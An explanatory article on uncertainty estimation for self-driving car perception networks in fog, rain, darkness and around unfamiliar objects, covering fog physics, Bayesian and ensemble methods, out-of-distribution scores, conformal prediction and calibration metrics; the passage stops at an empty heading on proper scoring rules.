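# Uncertainty estimation for driving perception in fog, rain, darkness and among unknown objects

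## What a driving perception system can be unsure about

A self-driving car's perception system is the software that works out what surrounds the car from sensor readings. These are mostly camera images, and in many cars also readings from radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The system consists largely of neural networks, programs with internal numbers (weights) that training adjusts until the outputs match the labels on a large set of example images. A second program, the planner, uses the resulting description of the road to set the car's speed and path. Uncertainty estimation measures how likely each output of a perception network is to be wrong. These estimates matter most where errors are most likely, which in driving means adverse conditions (fog, rain, snow and night) and objects that the training images did not include.

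### Three tasks and a planner

Most of the research concerns three tasks. Semantic segmentation gives every pixel of an image a class such as road, car or person. Depth estimation gives every pixel a distance. Object detection draws a box around each road user in the image and names its class.

Segmentation and detection networks attach a confidence between 0 and 1 to each output, but ordinary training does not guarantee that outputs with confidence 0.9 are right nine times in ten. An ordinary depth network outputs only a distance, with no confidence. When a detection network misses a pedestrian, it produces no box and therefore no confidence for that pedestrian. A segmentation network still assigns some class, with some confidence, to the pixels where the pedestrian stands.

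A planner needs to know how uncertain a distance estimate is, as well as the estimate itself. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h and its depth network puts a stationary object 40 m ahead. With a delay of one second and firm braking at 6 m/s², the car needs about 30 m to stop. If the true distance lies between 38 and 42 m, the planner can wait for the next few images before it commits to a hard stop. If the same 40 m estimate could mean anything from 25 to 55 m, the car has to brake at once, and if the object is at the near end of that range, the car can't stop in time.

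A car can respond to a doubtful output by braking, slowing down, giving more weight to another sensor or handing control to a driver. More generally, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) point out in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that a decision-maker can often refuse or delay a decision. Kendall and Gal (2017) opened *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* with a fatal crash in May 2016 in which, by their account, an assisted driving system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. They argued that the system might have made a better decision if it had assigned high uncertainty to that error. This argument holds only if uncertainty rises on exactly the inputs where the network errs, which is hardest to assume in fog, in darkness and among unfamiliar objects.

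### Fog

Fog consists of water droplets that scatter light. They deflect part of an object's light out of its path to the camera, and they deflect daylight from all around into that path. Distant things therefore lose contrast and fade towards a uniform pale grey. (The fade is grey because fog scatters all visible wavelengths about equally; *SynFog* (2024), a dataset of simulated fog, accordingly uses one scattering coefficient for every colour.)

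The standard description is Koschmieder's law. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, used it to add computed fog to clear photographs of streets:

*I* = *J t* + *A* (1 − *t*), with *t* = exp(−*β d*)

Here *I* is the light that the camera records at a pixel, and *J* is the light it would record there on a clear day. *A* is the atmospheric light, the brightness of the fog itself. The transmission *t* is the share of the object's own light that reaches the camera. It falls exponentially with the distance *d*, at a rate given by the attenuation coefficient *β*, which is larger in thicker fog.

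If *β* is 0.06 per metre, exp(−1.5), or 22%, of the light from an object 25 m away arrives, and exp(−3), or 5%, from an object 50 m away. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which transmission falls to 5%, so this fog has a visibility of 50 m. In general, visibility equals 2.996/*β*. Fog is defined as visibility under 1 km, so the thinnest fog has a *β* of about 0.003 per metre. Hahner, Dai and colleagues (2019) simulated five fog densities in *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data*. The first two columns below are theirs, and the rest are calculated from the formula.

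| *β* (per metre) | Visibility | Own light arriving from 25 m | from 50 m | from 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 600 m | 88% | 78% | 61% |
| 0.01 | 300 m | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.02 | 150 m | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| 0.03 | 100 m | 47% | 22% | 5% |
| 0.06 | 50 m | 22% | 5% | 0.25% |

Contrast shrinks in the same proportion. Suppose a pedestrian's coat and the wall just behind it differ by 100 steps on a linear brightness scale of 256. The fog adds the same *A* (1 − *t*) to both, so that term cancels and the difference becomes 100 × *t*. At *β* = 0.06, the difference is 22 steps from 25 m, 5 steps from 50 m, and a quarter of a step from 100 m. At 100 m, even a noiseless camera would usually record the same number for both.

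The formula makes simplifications that recur whenever researchers simulate fog instead of photographing it. It treats the fog as equally dense everywhere and *A* as constant across the image. Sakaridis and colleagues say a constant *A* is generally valid only by day, because at night headlamps and street lights illuminate the fog unevenly. The formula also needs *d*, the length of the light's path, but Hahner and colleagues note that driving datasets commonly give depth, measured straight ahead from the image plane. At the edge of a camera's view, 50 degrees off the axis, an object at a depth of 25 m is 39 m away. In fog with 50 m visibility, 10% of its light reaches the camera, but using the depth as *d* would give 22%.

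The same scattering affects lidar twice, because its pulse has to cross the fog out and back. Droplets near the car also return echoes that show up as false points. Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter (2019) tested four automotive lidars of the time in a fog chamber for *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog*. Once visibility fell below 40 m, the sensors' range dropped well below 25 m, even for a panel that reflected 90% of the light. Fog should hardly affect automotive radar, because the radar's wavelength of about 4 mm is far larger than a fog droplet, which measures 0.001 to 0.04 mm. For that reason, Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, left the radar readings in their simulated fog dataset unchanged.

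### Rain and night

A falling raindrop moves several centimetres during an exposure of a hundredth of a second and leaves a bright streak in the image across whatever is behind it. The streaks appear elsewhere in the next image, which often shows what they hid. Drops on the lens or windscreen hide things for longer, because each one acts as a small, out-of-focus lens that blurs or distorts the same part of every image until a wiper or the wind removes it. Heavy rain also obscures distant objects much as fog does, and a wet road reflects lamps and vehicles, so bright shapes show up where there is only asphalt.

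The main problem at night is a lack of light. A camera sensor converts photons into electrons and the electrons into a voltage, which it rounds to a whole number. In *MUAD*, Franchi, Yu and colleagues (2022) simulated each of these steps for their dataset of rendered street scenes. Photons arrive at random, so when a pixel collects *N* on average, the count varies by about √*N* between exposures. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons by day therefore fluctuates by about 1%, and one that collects 100 at night by about 10%, before the electronics add more noise. Amplifying the signal also amplifies the noise, and a longer exposure blurs moving objects, since a car at 50 km/h travels almost half a metre in a thirtieth of a second.

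Lamps such as oncoming headlights cause the opposite problem, because they deliver more light than the pixels can register. The affected pixels all record the maximum value, so that patch of the image shows no detail. Light scattering inside the lens spreads the glare to neighbouring pixels, which can also hide a pedestrian beside the headlight.

### Four sources of doubt

A single pedestrian at the roadside can illustrate the different reasons a network has to be wrong.

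Two photographs of a pedestrian taken a moment apart at dusk differ slightly in every pixel because of sensor noise. This noise can make the network label her a person in one and part of a hedge in the other.

In fog with 50 m visibility, a person standing 100 m away changes the camera image by no more than a rounding error. Neither a better network nor longer training would make it possible to tell from that one image whether the person is there, because the information never reached the camera.

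If she is 20 m away in the same fog, about 30% of her light reaches the camera, leaving an outline that a human viewer would probably find easily. A network trained only on images from clear days may still miss her, because none of them showed a pale figure at low contrast. The difference between the images a network was trained on and those it receives in use is called distribution shift, and in this case the conditions have shifted.

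Finally, a moose might stand in her place on a clear day. The image is sharp, but if "moose" was not among the training classes, the network must give the animal's pixels the label of some other class. An object whose class was absent from the training data is called out-of-distribution (OOD), so an object is OOD only relative to a particular training set. To test for OOD objects, Franchi and colleagues kept nine classes out of their training images, including moose and bears but also bicycles and motorcycles.

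Fog can impair a detector both by removing information and by being absent from its training images, and one experiment gives a rough idea of how much each matters. Panwar and colleagues trained an object detector on clear images from a driving simulator and scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards finding the objects with few false alarms. It scored 0.692 on clear test images and 0.272 on the same scenes in fog with 50 m visibility, where it found 25% of the vehicles instead of 62%. A detector of the same design that they trained on such fog scored 0.647. Training on suitable images therefore recovered about nine tenths of the loss, so most of the loss in these figures came from what the training set lacked, although Panwar and colleagues stress that fog destroys information, as it certainly does at long range.

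That split calls for some caution because the score after retraining does not cleanly measure what was lost to fog. In fog with 100 m visibility, the fog-trained detector scored 0.716, better than the clear-weather detector did on clear images. Panwar and colleagues attribute this to fog hiding distracting background. The test also covered only vehicles, not pedestrians, and half of the scenes are night scenes, for which constant atmospheric light is a doubtful assumption.

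### Two kinds of uncertainty

Researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or missing information in the input, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and suitable training data would reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the first kind with the toss of a fair coin, whose result is uncertain even to someone who knows all about the coin. Their example of the second is whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A reader may be just as unsure of this, but a dictionary settles it.

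A single probability can hide which of the two kinds of uncertainty is present. Suppose one person knows that a coin is fair, and another knows nothing about a second coin and considers every degree of bias equally likely. Both must give one half as the probability of heads. In the same way, a confidence of 0.5 for "pedestrian" might mean that half of all images like this one contain a pedestrian, or that the training data contain nothing like this image.

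Kendall and Gal mapped both kinds of uncertainty for segmented street scenes. The aleatoric estimate was high along object borders and for things far from the camera. The epistemic estimate was high on pixels that were unusual or hard to interpret, including a footpath that the network failed to segment and that the aleatoric estimate did not flag. They concluded that aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify inputs unlike the training data. They also argued that training on large image collections removes most epistemic uncertainty, so modelling aleatoric uncertainty is most useful. That is plausible for the conditions a collection covers, but it gives little reason to expect low epistemic uncertainty in fog if the collection contains no fog.

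The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty often matters in a moving car, though Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that it may not when the planner must act immediately and has only one possible action. Approaching an object in fog restores information, since transmission at *β* = 0.06 rises from 22% at 25 m to 55% at 10 m, so a car that slows down can get a better image before it reaches the object. If the network has learned nothing about moose, approaching one only gives it a larger image of an animal it still doesn't know. Engineers would need another sensor to deal with the fog and different training data to deal with the moose.

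It is less clear than the definitions suggest which conditions cause which kind of uncertainty. Franchi and colleagues built their dataset on the hypothesis that unfamiliar weather causes aleatoric uncertainty and unfamiliar objects cause epistemic uncertainty, but the retraining result above indicates that much of fog's effect is epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that the distinction depends on the setting, since measuring one more feature can make aleatoric uncertainty reducible by learning. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that some epistemic uncertainty remains no matter how much more data is collected from the same source.

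### Kinds of evidence

Hüllermeier and Waegeman also warn that uncertainty becomes difficult, if not impossible, to assess when the data may change abruptly between training and use. This applies to estimates of both kinds of uncertainty. A trained network produces the estimate as well as the answer, so fog that makes the answer unreliable can make the estimate unreliable too. Whether it does is an empirical question, on which there are several kinds of evidence.

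Theory and laboratory tests can show whether a method can distinguish uncertainty due to missing information from uncertainty due to missing training, because the experimenter controls how much of each is missing. Counts of what public driving datasets contain show which conditions and objects a network could have learned from them, and for which ones researchers can check its uncertainty estimates.

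Experiments use three kinds of synthetic image. A rendered image comes entirely from a graphics engine or driving simulator. An altered image is a real photograph to which someone has added fog, rain, glare or an object. A generated image comes from a generative model, such as a diffusion model, that works from a text prompt or a map of labels. In a simulator, researchers can thicken the fog over an otherwise unchanged street and test whether the uncertainty rises. The result may not hold on real roads, and Panwar and colleagues advise validating any result from their dataset on real measurements before applying it to real fog.

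Measurements on real photographs address that question directly, but suitable photographs are hard to collect and label. Researchers can't control the weather, and a foggy photograph seldom has a clear counterpart with the same traffic and light. Hahner and colleagues point out that poor visibility also makes it harder for people to label the images precisely. Investigations of cars in use cover the whole vehicle and its driver. They can establish whether poor visibility played a part in particular crashes, but not how often an uncertainty estimate is right.

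## How perception networks produce an uncertainty estimate

The simplest uncertainty estimate uses numbers that a segmentation network already computes when it chooses a class. For each pixel, the last layer produces one score, or logit, per class. The softmax function turns these logits *z* into positive numbers that add up to 1:

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*)

If the logits for road, car and person are 4, 1 and 0, the softmax outputs are about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. The largest, called the maximum softmax probability, usually serves as the network's confidence. Entropy, *H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*, also takes the other classes into account. Outputs of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have the same maximum as outputs of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, but a lower entropy (0.69 versus 1.04) because only two classes remain possible. Both measures come from the same forward pass, or run of the network, that produces the segmentation,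 so they add almost no computation.

There is some reason to read softmax outputs as probabilities, because the usual training loss is a proper scoring rule, which means that a network gets the best average score by outputting the true probabilities (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, 2016). If half of the training images with a certain grey smudge contain a pedestrian, the best output for that smudge is a pedestrian probability of 0.5. Softmax confidence can therefore reflect the kinds of noise and ambiguity in the training images, but the loss does not constrain the output on images unlike any of them.

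*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) illustrates how softmax confidence can be high far from the training data. Suppose that an image feature *x* ranges from −1 to 1 in the training data, and that the network has learned a logit for "car" that exceeds the logit for "person" by 2*x*. At *x* = 1, the edge of the training data, the confidence in "car" is 0.88. At *x* = 5, where the network has had no examples, the difference is 10 and the confidence is 0.99995. Many networks are built from piecewise-linear units, so their logits tend to keep growing beyond the training data. Softmax also has no "none of these" option, so even for a pixel showing a moose, the probabilities of the classes the network knows must sum to 1.

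### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling takes little computation and can correct confidence that is generally too high on familiar images. It divides every logit by the same number *T* before the softmax. Engineers choose *T* after training, by minimising the usual loss on labelled images kept out of the training set. With *T* = 2, the logits 4, 1 and 0 from the first example become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence in "road" drops from 0.94 to 0.74. The order of the classes stays the same, so the segmentation doesn't change.

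A value of *T* fitted on clear days corrects the average overconfidence on clear days. Fog may require a different value, and the method does not detect when it does. The method also does little to correct overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs. In the example with *x* = 5, a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence only from 0.99995 to 0.993.

### Networks that output a variance

An ordinary depth network has no softmax, so its uncertainty has to come from somewhere else. Kendall and Gal added a second output, so that the network produces a variance *σ*² for each pixel as well as a distance *μ*. They derived a loss that trains both outputs together, the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, where *y* is the true distance:

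*L* = (*y* − *μ*)² / (2*σ*²) + ½ log *σ*²

Nobody has to label the uncertainty. A large variance reduces the first term, which contains the error, but increases the second. These are the values of the loss for two errors and three values of *σ*, calculated from the formula:

| Error | *σ* = 1 m | *σ* = 10 m | *σ* = 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.5 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 10 m | 50 | 2.8 | 4.6 |

For a given error, the loss is smallest when *σ* equals the size of that error. The error is unknown when the network makes a prediction, so the network learns to predict the typical size of its errors on similar pixels. Kendall and Gal found high values at object borders and far from the camera, as in segmentation, and also on reflective surfaces.

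The variance also changes what the network learns about distance. An error's influence on the weights is proportional to (*y* − *μ*)/*σ*², so the same error has a hundredth of the influence at *σ* = 10 m that it has at *σ* = 1 m. Kendall and Gal call this learned attenuation, and it reduces the effect of wrong labels and of pixels too noisy to learn from. By the same formula, it also slows learning on pixels that are difficult but learnable, such as those of a distant pedestrian.

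Kendall and Gal's network outputs the logarithm of the variance, which avoids dividing by zero. For depth, they assumed a Laplace distribution instead of a Gaussian, so the loss uses the absolute error instead of the squared error, which they found usually works better. For segmentation, they had the network output a mean and a variance for each logit, drew many random logits from that distribution and averaged the resulting softmax outputs. Only the sampling and softmax are repeated, so both tasks need little extra computation.

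### Variances for detection boxes

Object detectors have a similar gap. YOLOv3, a fast detector from 2018, outputs four coordinates for each box (two for the centre, one each for width and height), an objectness score for whether the box contains an object, and a score for each class. The scores lie between 0 and 1, but the coordinates come without any confidence. Choi, Chun and colleagues (2019), in *Gaussian YOLOv3*, replaced each coordinate with a mean and a variance and trained them with the Gaussian loss. A sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, keeps the variances on the same scale as the scores. The detector then ranks each box by

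objectness × class score × (1 − average variance of the four coordinates)

A box with scores of 0.9 and 0.9 and an average variance of 0.1 gets a final score of 0.73. With an average variance of 0.6, the final score is 0.32, which may fall below the threshold for reporting an object. The change adds 0.04% to the computation. On KITTI and BDD, two datasets of real driving images, Choi and colleagues found that it produced about 41% fewer false detections and 4 to 7% more correct ones.

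In fog, such filtering could remove a pedestrian from the output because a blurred outline makes the edges of the pedestrian's box uncertain, which lowers its score. A planner would be better off with an uncertain box than with none. The variances also describe only where a box lies, so they give no information about objects the detector misses.

### Repeated runs with dropout

A variance output is trained on the same images as the rest of the network, so it will not necessarily be large for an unfamiliar image. Another approach is to obtain several predictions for the same image and measure how much they differ. The predictions should agree where the training data determine the answer, and can differ more elsewhere.

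Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, which helps to prevent a network from fitting its training data too closely. Engineers normally leave all units on after training. Gal and Ghahramani proposed keeping dropout active and running the same image through the network *T* times, a method now known as Monte Carlo (MC) dropout. (This *T* has nothing to do with the temperature.) For segmentation, the average of the *T* softmax outputs gives the class probabilities, and the entropy of that average gives the uncertainty. For depth, the average distance *μ* is the estimate and the spread of the individual distances *yₜ* is the uncertainty:

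*μ* = (1/*T*) Σ *yₜ*, and *s*² = (1/(*T* − 1)) Σ (*yₜ* − *μ*)²

Kendall and Gal tested both kinds of estimate on images unlike the training data. When they gave images of rooms to a segmentation network trained on street scenes, the spread between its runs was almost nine times as large as on street test images. They also state that the aleatoric estimate, which comes from the variance output, does not rise on such data. Their depth results are consistent with this, as the average predicted variance went from 0.49 on familiar scenes to 0.46 on indoor ones. In segmentation, however, the aleatoric entropy more than doubled, from 0.11 to 0.26. A learned variance may therefore rise on unfamiliar images, though the spread between runs rose far more.

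Researchers disagree about what that spread means. Gal and Ghahramani proved that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference in a particular statistical model, a deep Gaussian process. On this interpretation, each run in effect draws one of the many sets of weights that are plausible given the training data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues object that engineers often fix the share of dropped units in advance, whereas any sensible approximation to Bayesian inference must depend on the data. They find it more plausible that MC dropout averages the predictions of many networks that share weights. If they are right, the spread can still show which pixels are more doubtful than others, but there is less reason to trust its size in metres.

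MC dropout needs no extra training if the network already uses dropout, but each estimate needs *T* forward passes. Gal and Ghahramani noted that the passes can run in parallel and take no longer than one. Kendall and Gal found this difficult in practice because graphics processors have limited memory. Their network took 150 ms to process one image of 640 × 480 pixels, and 50 passes often made such a network 50 times slower. At that rate, one estimate would take 7.5 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h covers about 100 m. Networks with dropout only in the last few layers need much less extra computation, since the earlier layers run only once.

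### Ensembles of networks

A deep ensemble compares the predictions of separately trained networks. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five by default. They found that starting each network from different random weights and showing it the training images in a different order was enough to make the networks differ. Training each network on its own random sample of the data, drawn with replacement, made the results worse because each sample contains only about 63% of the distinct images.

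For segmentation, the ensemble averages the class probabilities of its *M* members. For depth, each member *m* outputs its own mean and variance, and the ensemble combines them:

*μ*\* = (1/*M*) Σ *μₘ*

*σ*\*² = (1/*M*) Σ (*σₘ*² + *μₘ*²) − *μ*\*²

The second line equals the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means. Suppose five networks each output a *σ* of 2 m for an object. If they estimate its distance as 39, 40, 40, 40 and 41 m, the combined estimate is 40 m with a *σ*\* of 2.1 m. If they estimate 28, 35, 40, 45 and 52 m, the combined estimate is still 40 m, but *σ*\* is 8.5 m. Researchers usually interpret the average variance as aleatoric uncertainty and the variance of the means as epistemic uncertainty.

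An ensemble of five networks needs five times the training, memory and computation of one network. Sub-ensembles need less because they share the encoder, the large first part of the network that extracts visual features, and duplicate only the final part that turns those features into distances. Agreement among the members of either type is weaker evidence of a correct estimate than it seems, because they learn from the same images. If those images include no fog, all five networks may miss the same faint pedestrian in fog.

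### A second network that predicts errors

A car maker may want to add uncertainty estimates to a depth network that it can't retrain, for instance because it lacks the training code. Yu, Franchi and Aldea (2021), in *SLURP*, left such a network *f* unchanged and trained a second network *g* to predict its errors. The training target for each pixel is

tanh(*λ* |*f*(*x*) − *y*|)

where *x* is the image, *y* the true distance and *λ* a scaling constant. The tanh function keeps the target between 0 and 1, so a few enormous errors can't dominate training. With *λ* = 0.1 per metre, an error of 1 m becomes 0.10, one of 10 m becomes 0.76 and one of 30 m becomes 0.995.

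The second network receives the image and the finished depth map. Yu and colleagues had noticed that errors gather along edges in the depth map and on small or distant objects that appear in the image but are missing from the depth map. Comparing the two inputs can reveal these missing objects. The method doesn't change the accuracy of *f*, but it requires another training run and a pass through a second network.

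In principle this approach covers every source of error, since *g* is trained to predict the error itself. But *g* can only learn from the errors that *f* made on the available labelled images. If those images show only clear days, neither network has been trained on fog.

### Scores for unknown objects

For unknown objects, the uncertainty estimate must instead indicate whether a pixel belongs to any known class. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) distinguishes methods by whether they retrain the segmentation network or leave it frozen, and by whether they train with stand-in unknown objects, a practice called outlier exposure.

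Some scores that need little computation use the logits directly, because softmax discards their overall size. Suppose the logits for three classes are 12, 4 and 3 on a car and 5, −3 and −4 on a moose. The differences between classes are the same, so the highest softmax probability is 0.9995 in both cases, but the maximum logit is 12 for the car and only 5 for the moose. The energy score, −log Σ exp(*zⱼ*), also reflects the logits' overall size, but it uses all of them. Both scores rely on unknown objects producing small logits. That is plausible for an animal that resembles no known class, but in Gal and Ghahramani's sketch, the unfamiliar input had the larger logit.

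Other methods measure distance in feature space. The encoder describes each part of the image by a list of numbers, called a feature vector, and similar things tend to have similar vectors. In the simplest version, the software stores typical vectors for each class and scores a new pixel by its distance from the nearest one. PixOOD, from the Czech Technical University in Prague, uses such features to compute a calibrated score for each class. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) reports that this score corresponds directly to a false alarm rate on the training data, so a threshold of 0.05 would wrongly flag about 5% of familiar pixels. That rate may not hold in bad weather, because fog may also move the features of an ordinary road away from the stored vectors.

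Mask classifiers change the segmentation network itself. Instead of classifying every pixel separately, such a network proposes a set of masks, each marking a region, and assigns a class to each mask as a whole. A sigmoid gives every pixel a score between 0 and 1 for each mask, and these scores need not add up to 1. A moose's pixels can therefore have low scores in every mask that belongs to a known class. *Maskomaly* (2023) turns this into a score for each pixel:

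*o* = minₙ (1 − *mₙ* · maxᵢ *pₙᵢ*)

Here *mₙ* is the pixel's score in mask *n*, *pₙᵢ* is the probability that the mask shows class *i*, and the minimum runs over all masks of known classes. A pixel that scores 0.97 in a mask with a 0.98 probability of showing "road" gets *o* = 0.05. A pixel whose best match is a score of 0.2 in a mask with a 0.9 probability of showing "vegetation" gets *o* = 0.82.

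*RbA* (2022), short for "rejected by all", also builds its score from the known-class probabilities of a mask classifier. *RbA* reports far fewer false alarms than entropy at the edges between known classes. Entropy is high at all such edges. Between road and pavement, for example, a network may give both classes similar probabilities, though nothing unknown is there.

That advantage can come with less accurate confidence scores on known objects. Vu and colleagues describe a competition entry that combined the same encoder with either a mask classifier or a single linear layer followed by softmax. At the threshold that caught 95% of unknown-object pixels, the mask classifier wrongly flagged 4.5% of the other pixels, compared with 15.3% for the linear layer. On known objects, however, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 5.0 percentage points for the mask classifier and 1.8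 for the linear layer. The entrants caution that they did not adapt the mask classifier's confidence scores.

Outlier exposure may improve any of these scores, but the stand-in objects used in training may differ from what a car will meet. To address this mismatch, *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation* compares how well a pixel's features fit the known classes with how well they fit the stand-ins, and allows for uncertainty about the stand-ins in the comparison.

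### Estimates from pretrained networks

Since about 2023, many perception networks have started from a large encoder already trained on a vast collection of images. DINOv2, the encoder in the competition entry above, learned from images without labels. The entrants compared its smallest version with an encoder of the same size trained on the much smaller ImageNet collection, each with a linear layer on top. At the 95% threshold for unknown objects, false alarms fell from 38.6% with ImageNet to 20.2% with DINOv2. The gap between confidence and accuracy was low for both, at 1.7 points with ImageNet and 2.5 with DINOv2. The entrants used no calibration method and say they can't yet explain why the gap was so low.

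In *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models*, Landgraf, Qin and Ulrich (2025) added several uncertainty methods to DepthAnythingV2, a pretrained depth network, and measured the overhead of each. One of these methods runs the network on the original image, a copy flipped left to right and a copy flipped top to bottom, then measures how much the three depth maps differ.

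| Method | Parameters (smallest network) | Time per image (smallest) | Time per image (largest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 24.8 million | 13 ms | 57 ms |
| Mean and variance | 24.8 million | 13 ms | 57 ms |
| Sub-ensemble, ten output parts | 49.3 million | 37 ms | 132 ms |
| Flipped images, three passes | 24.8 million | 40 ms | 173 ms |
| MC dropout, ten passes | 24.8 million | 128 ms | 570 ms |

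MC dropout takes 570 ms on the largest network, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 8 m. The variance output added no measurable time and gave the best uncertainty estimates overall on three of the four datasets. It did poorly on aerial photographs, probably because the large distances in them inflate the loss. None of the four datasets tested performance in bad weather, so the ranking may not hold there.

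Some researchers have used uncertainty to train a network rather than to report it. *Enhancing Self-Driving Segmentation in Adverse Weather Conditions* (Ravindran, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning SAM2, a pretrained segmentation network, after measuring the spread *U* of each pixel over ten runs. The loss multiplies the segmentation error by exp(−*U*), which reduces the weight of the error when *U* is high, much as Kendall and Gal's loss does. It also adds a penalty for the average *U*. This penalty lowers the loss when the runs agree, whether or not they are right, so it could make the network overconfident. The paper evaluates only how well the network segments, and its overall scores for two different datasets are identical to three decimal places, which makes the reported gains hard to trust.

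### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction can turn any of these estimates into an interval, or a set of classes, that contains the truth with a chosen probability. For depth, engineers set aside *n* labelled images that played no part in training. For one object in each image they compute

*r* = |*y* − *μ*| / *σ*

which is the error in units of the network's own *σ*. They sort these *n* values and take the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, where *α* is the share of misses they are willing to accept. If that value is *q*, the interval for a new object is *μ* ± *qσ*.

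With 99 calibration images and *α* = 0.1, *q* is the 90th smallest value. If *q* is 2.1 and the network outputs 40 m with a *σ* of 3 m, the interval runs from 33.7 to 46.3 m. The guarantee requires the new image to come from the same source as the calibration images. Its *r* is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the first 90. This holds for any network, though a poor one produces wide intervals. The method requires no retraining or extra forward passes.

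For classification, engineers can use 1 minus the probability of the true class as *r*. The output is then the set of all classes with a probability of at least 1 − *q*, such as "person or cyclist". The guarantee does not cover objects outside the known classes, such as a moose, because the set cannot contain the right answer.

The guaranteed 90% coverage is also an average over all conditions. If 95% of images are clear and 5% foggy, coverage of 92% on the clear images and 52% on the foggy ones still averages 90%.

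The counting argument fails when the weather differs from that in the calibration images. Suppose that errors follow a normal distribution and that *q* gives 90% coverage on clear days. If fog doubles the errors while the network's *σ* stays the same, coverage falls to 59%, and if it triples them, to 42%. Coverage stays at 90% only if *σ* grows in step with the errors, because *r* then doesn't change.

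More generally, coverage is at least 1 − *α* − *d*, where *d* is the total variation distance between calibration and test conditions, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Clear images and images in dense fog hardly overlap, so a method calibrated on clear images is guaranteed almost no coverage in dense fog.

Engineers can restore the guarantee by calibrating separately for each kind of weather, if they have enough labelled images of each kind and the car can detect the current weather. They can also give more weight to calibration images that resemble current conditions. This requires knowing how much more common such images have become, and it can't work in fog if the calibration set contains no foggy images.

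## How an uncertainty estimate is scored

Researchers can check a distance estimate against a lidar measurement and a segmented image against hand-drawn labels, but Franchi and colleagues point out that they have no comparable reference for uncertainty. If a network gives a pixel a 0.7 probability of belonging to a pedestrian, and the pixel does belong to one, researchers can't tell from that pixel alone whether 0.7 was the right probability.

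Uncertainty estimates are scored over many pixels or objects. If the estimates are good, about 70% of outputs with confidence 0.7 should be right, wrong outputs should mostly have higher uncertainty than right ones, and the estimates should separate unknown objects from known ones. A method can pass one of these tests and fail another, so a claim of "better uncertainty" means little unless it names the score.

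### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Researchers sort pixels into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence *c* in each bin with the accuracy *a*, the share of its pixels that have the right class. They then average the gaps, weighting each by the number of pixels *n* in the bin:

ECE = Σₘ (*nₘ*/*N*) · |*aₘ* − *cₘ*|

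Suppose 800 pixels have a confidence of 0.95 and 90% of them are right, while another 200 have a confidence of 0.6 and 40% are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.05 and 0.2, so ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.08. If 100% and 80% of the pixels were right instead, ECE would still be 0.08, but the network would be underconfident, which is much less dangerous in a car than overconfidence.

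Opposite errors can also cancel within a bin. Suppose 80% of the pixels in a bin with confidence 0.8 come from clear images and 20% from foggy ones. If 90% of the clear pixels and 40% of the foggy pixels are classified correctly, the bin's accuracy is 80% and its gap is zero, although the confidence in fog is twice what it should be. Computing a separate ECE for each kind of weather would reveal this.

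Rare classes have little influence on ECE, because every pixel has the same weight and most pixels show things like road, buildings and sky. If pedestrians make up 1% of the pixels and the network labels them with 90% confidence but 50% accuracy, they add at most 0.004 to ECE. The usual accuracy score for segmentation, mean intersection over union (mIoU), gives pedestrians as much weight as road, because it measures the overlap between predicted and true regions for each class and then averages over the classes.

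A perfect ECE doesn't guarantee that confidence is useful. A network that is right on 80% of pixels and outputs a confidence of 0.8 everywhere has an ECE of zero, but its confidence can't help a planner tell which pixels are likely to be wrong. In *Estimating and Evaluating Regression Predictive Uncertainty in Deep Object Detectors*, Harakeh and Waslander (2021) similarly want predictions that are both calibrated and sharp, meaning concentrated around the true value.

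ECE also uses only the highest class probability. To include the others, *Rethinking Semi-supervised Segmentation Beyond Accuracy* (Landgraf, Hillemann and Ulrich, 2025) pairs it with two scores based on entropy. A pixel counts as uncertain if its entropy exceeds the median for its image. The first score is the share of certain pixels that are right, and the second is the share of wrong pixels that are uncertain. Suppose 50 of an image's 1,000 pixels are wrong, and 40 of those are in the uncertain half. The scores are 490/500, or 98%, and 40/50, or 80%. Random uncertainty would still give about 95% and 50%, so the first score is high for almost any accurate network. The median threshold also marks half of every image as uncertain, which would be of little use to a planner.

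These scores did reveal a difference that mIoU does not measure. Landgraf and colleagues compared a network trained only on labelled street photographs with UniMatchV2, which also learns from unlabelled ones. UniMatchV2 segmented more accurately, but where it was wrong, its uncertainty was high less often than the other network's.

### Proper scoring rules

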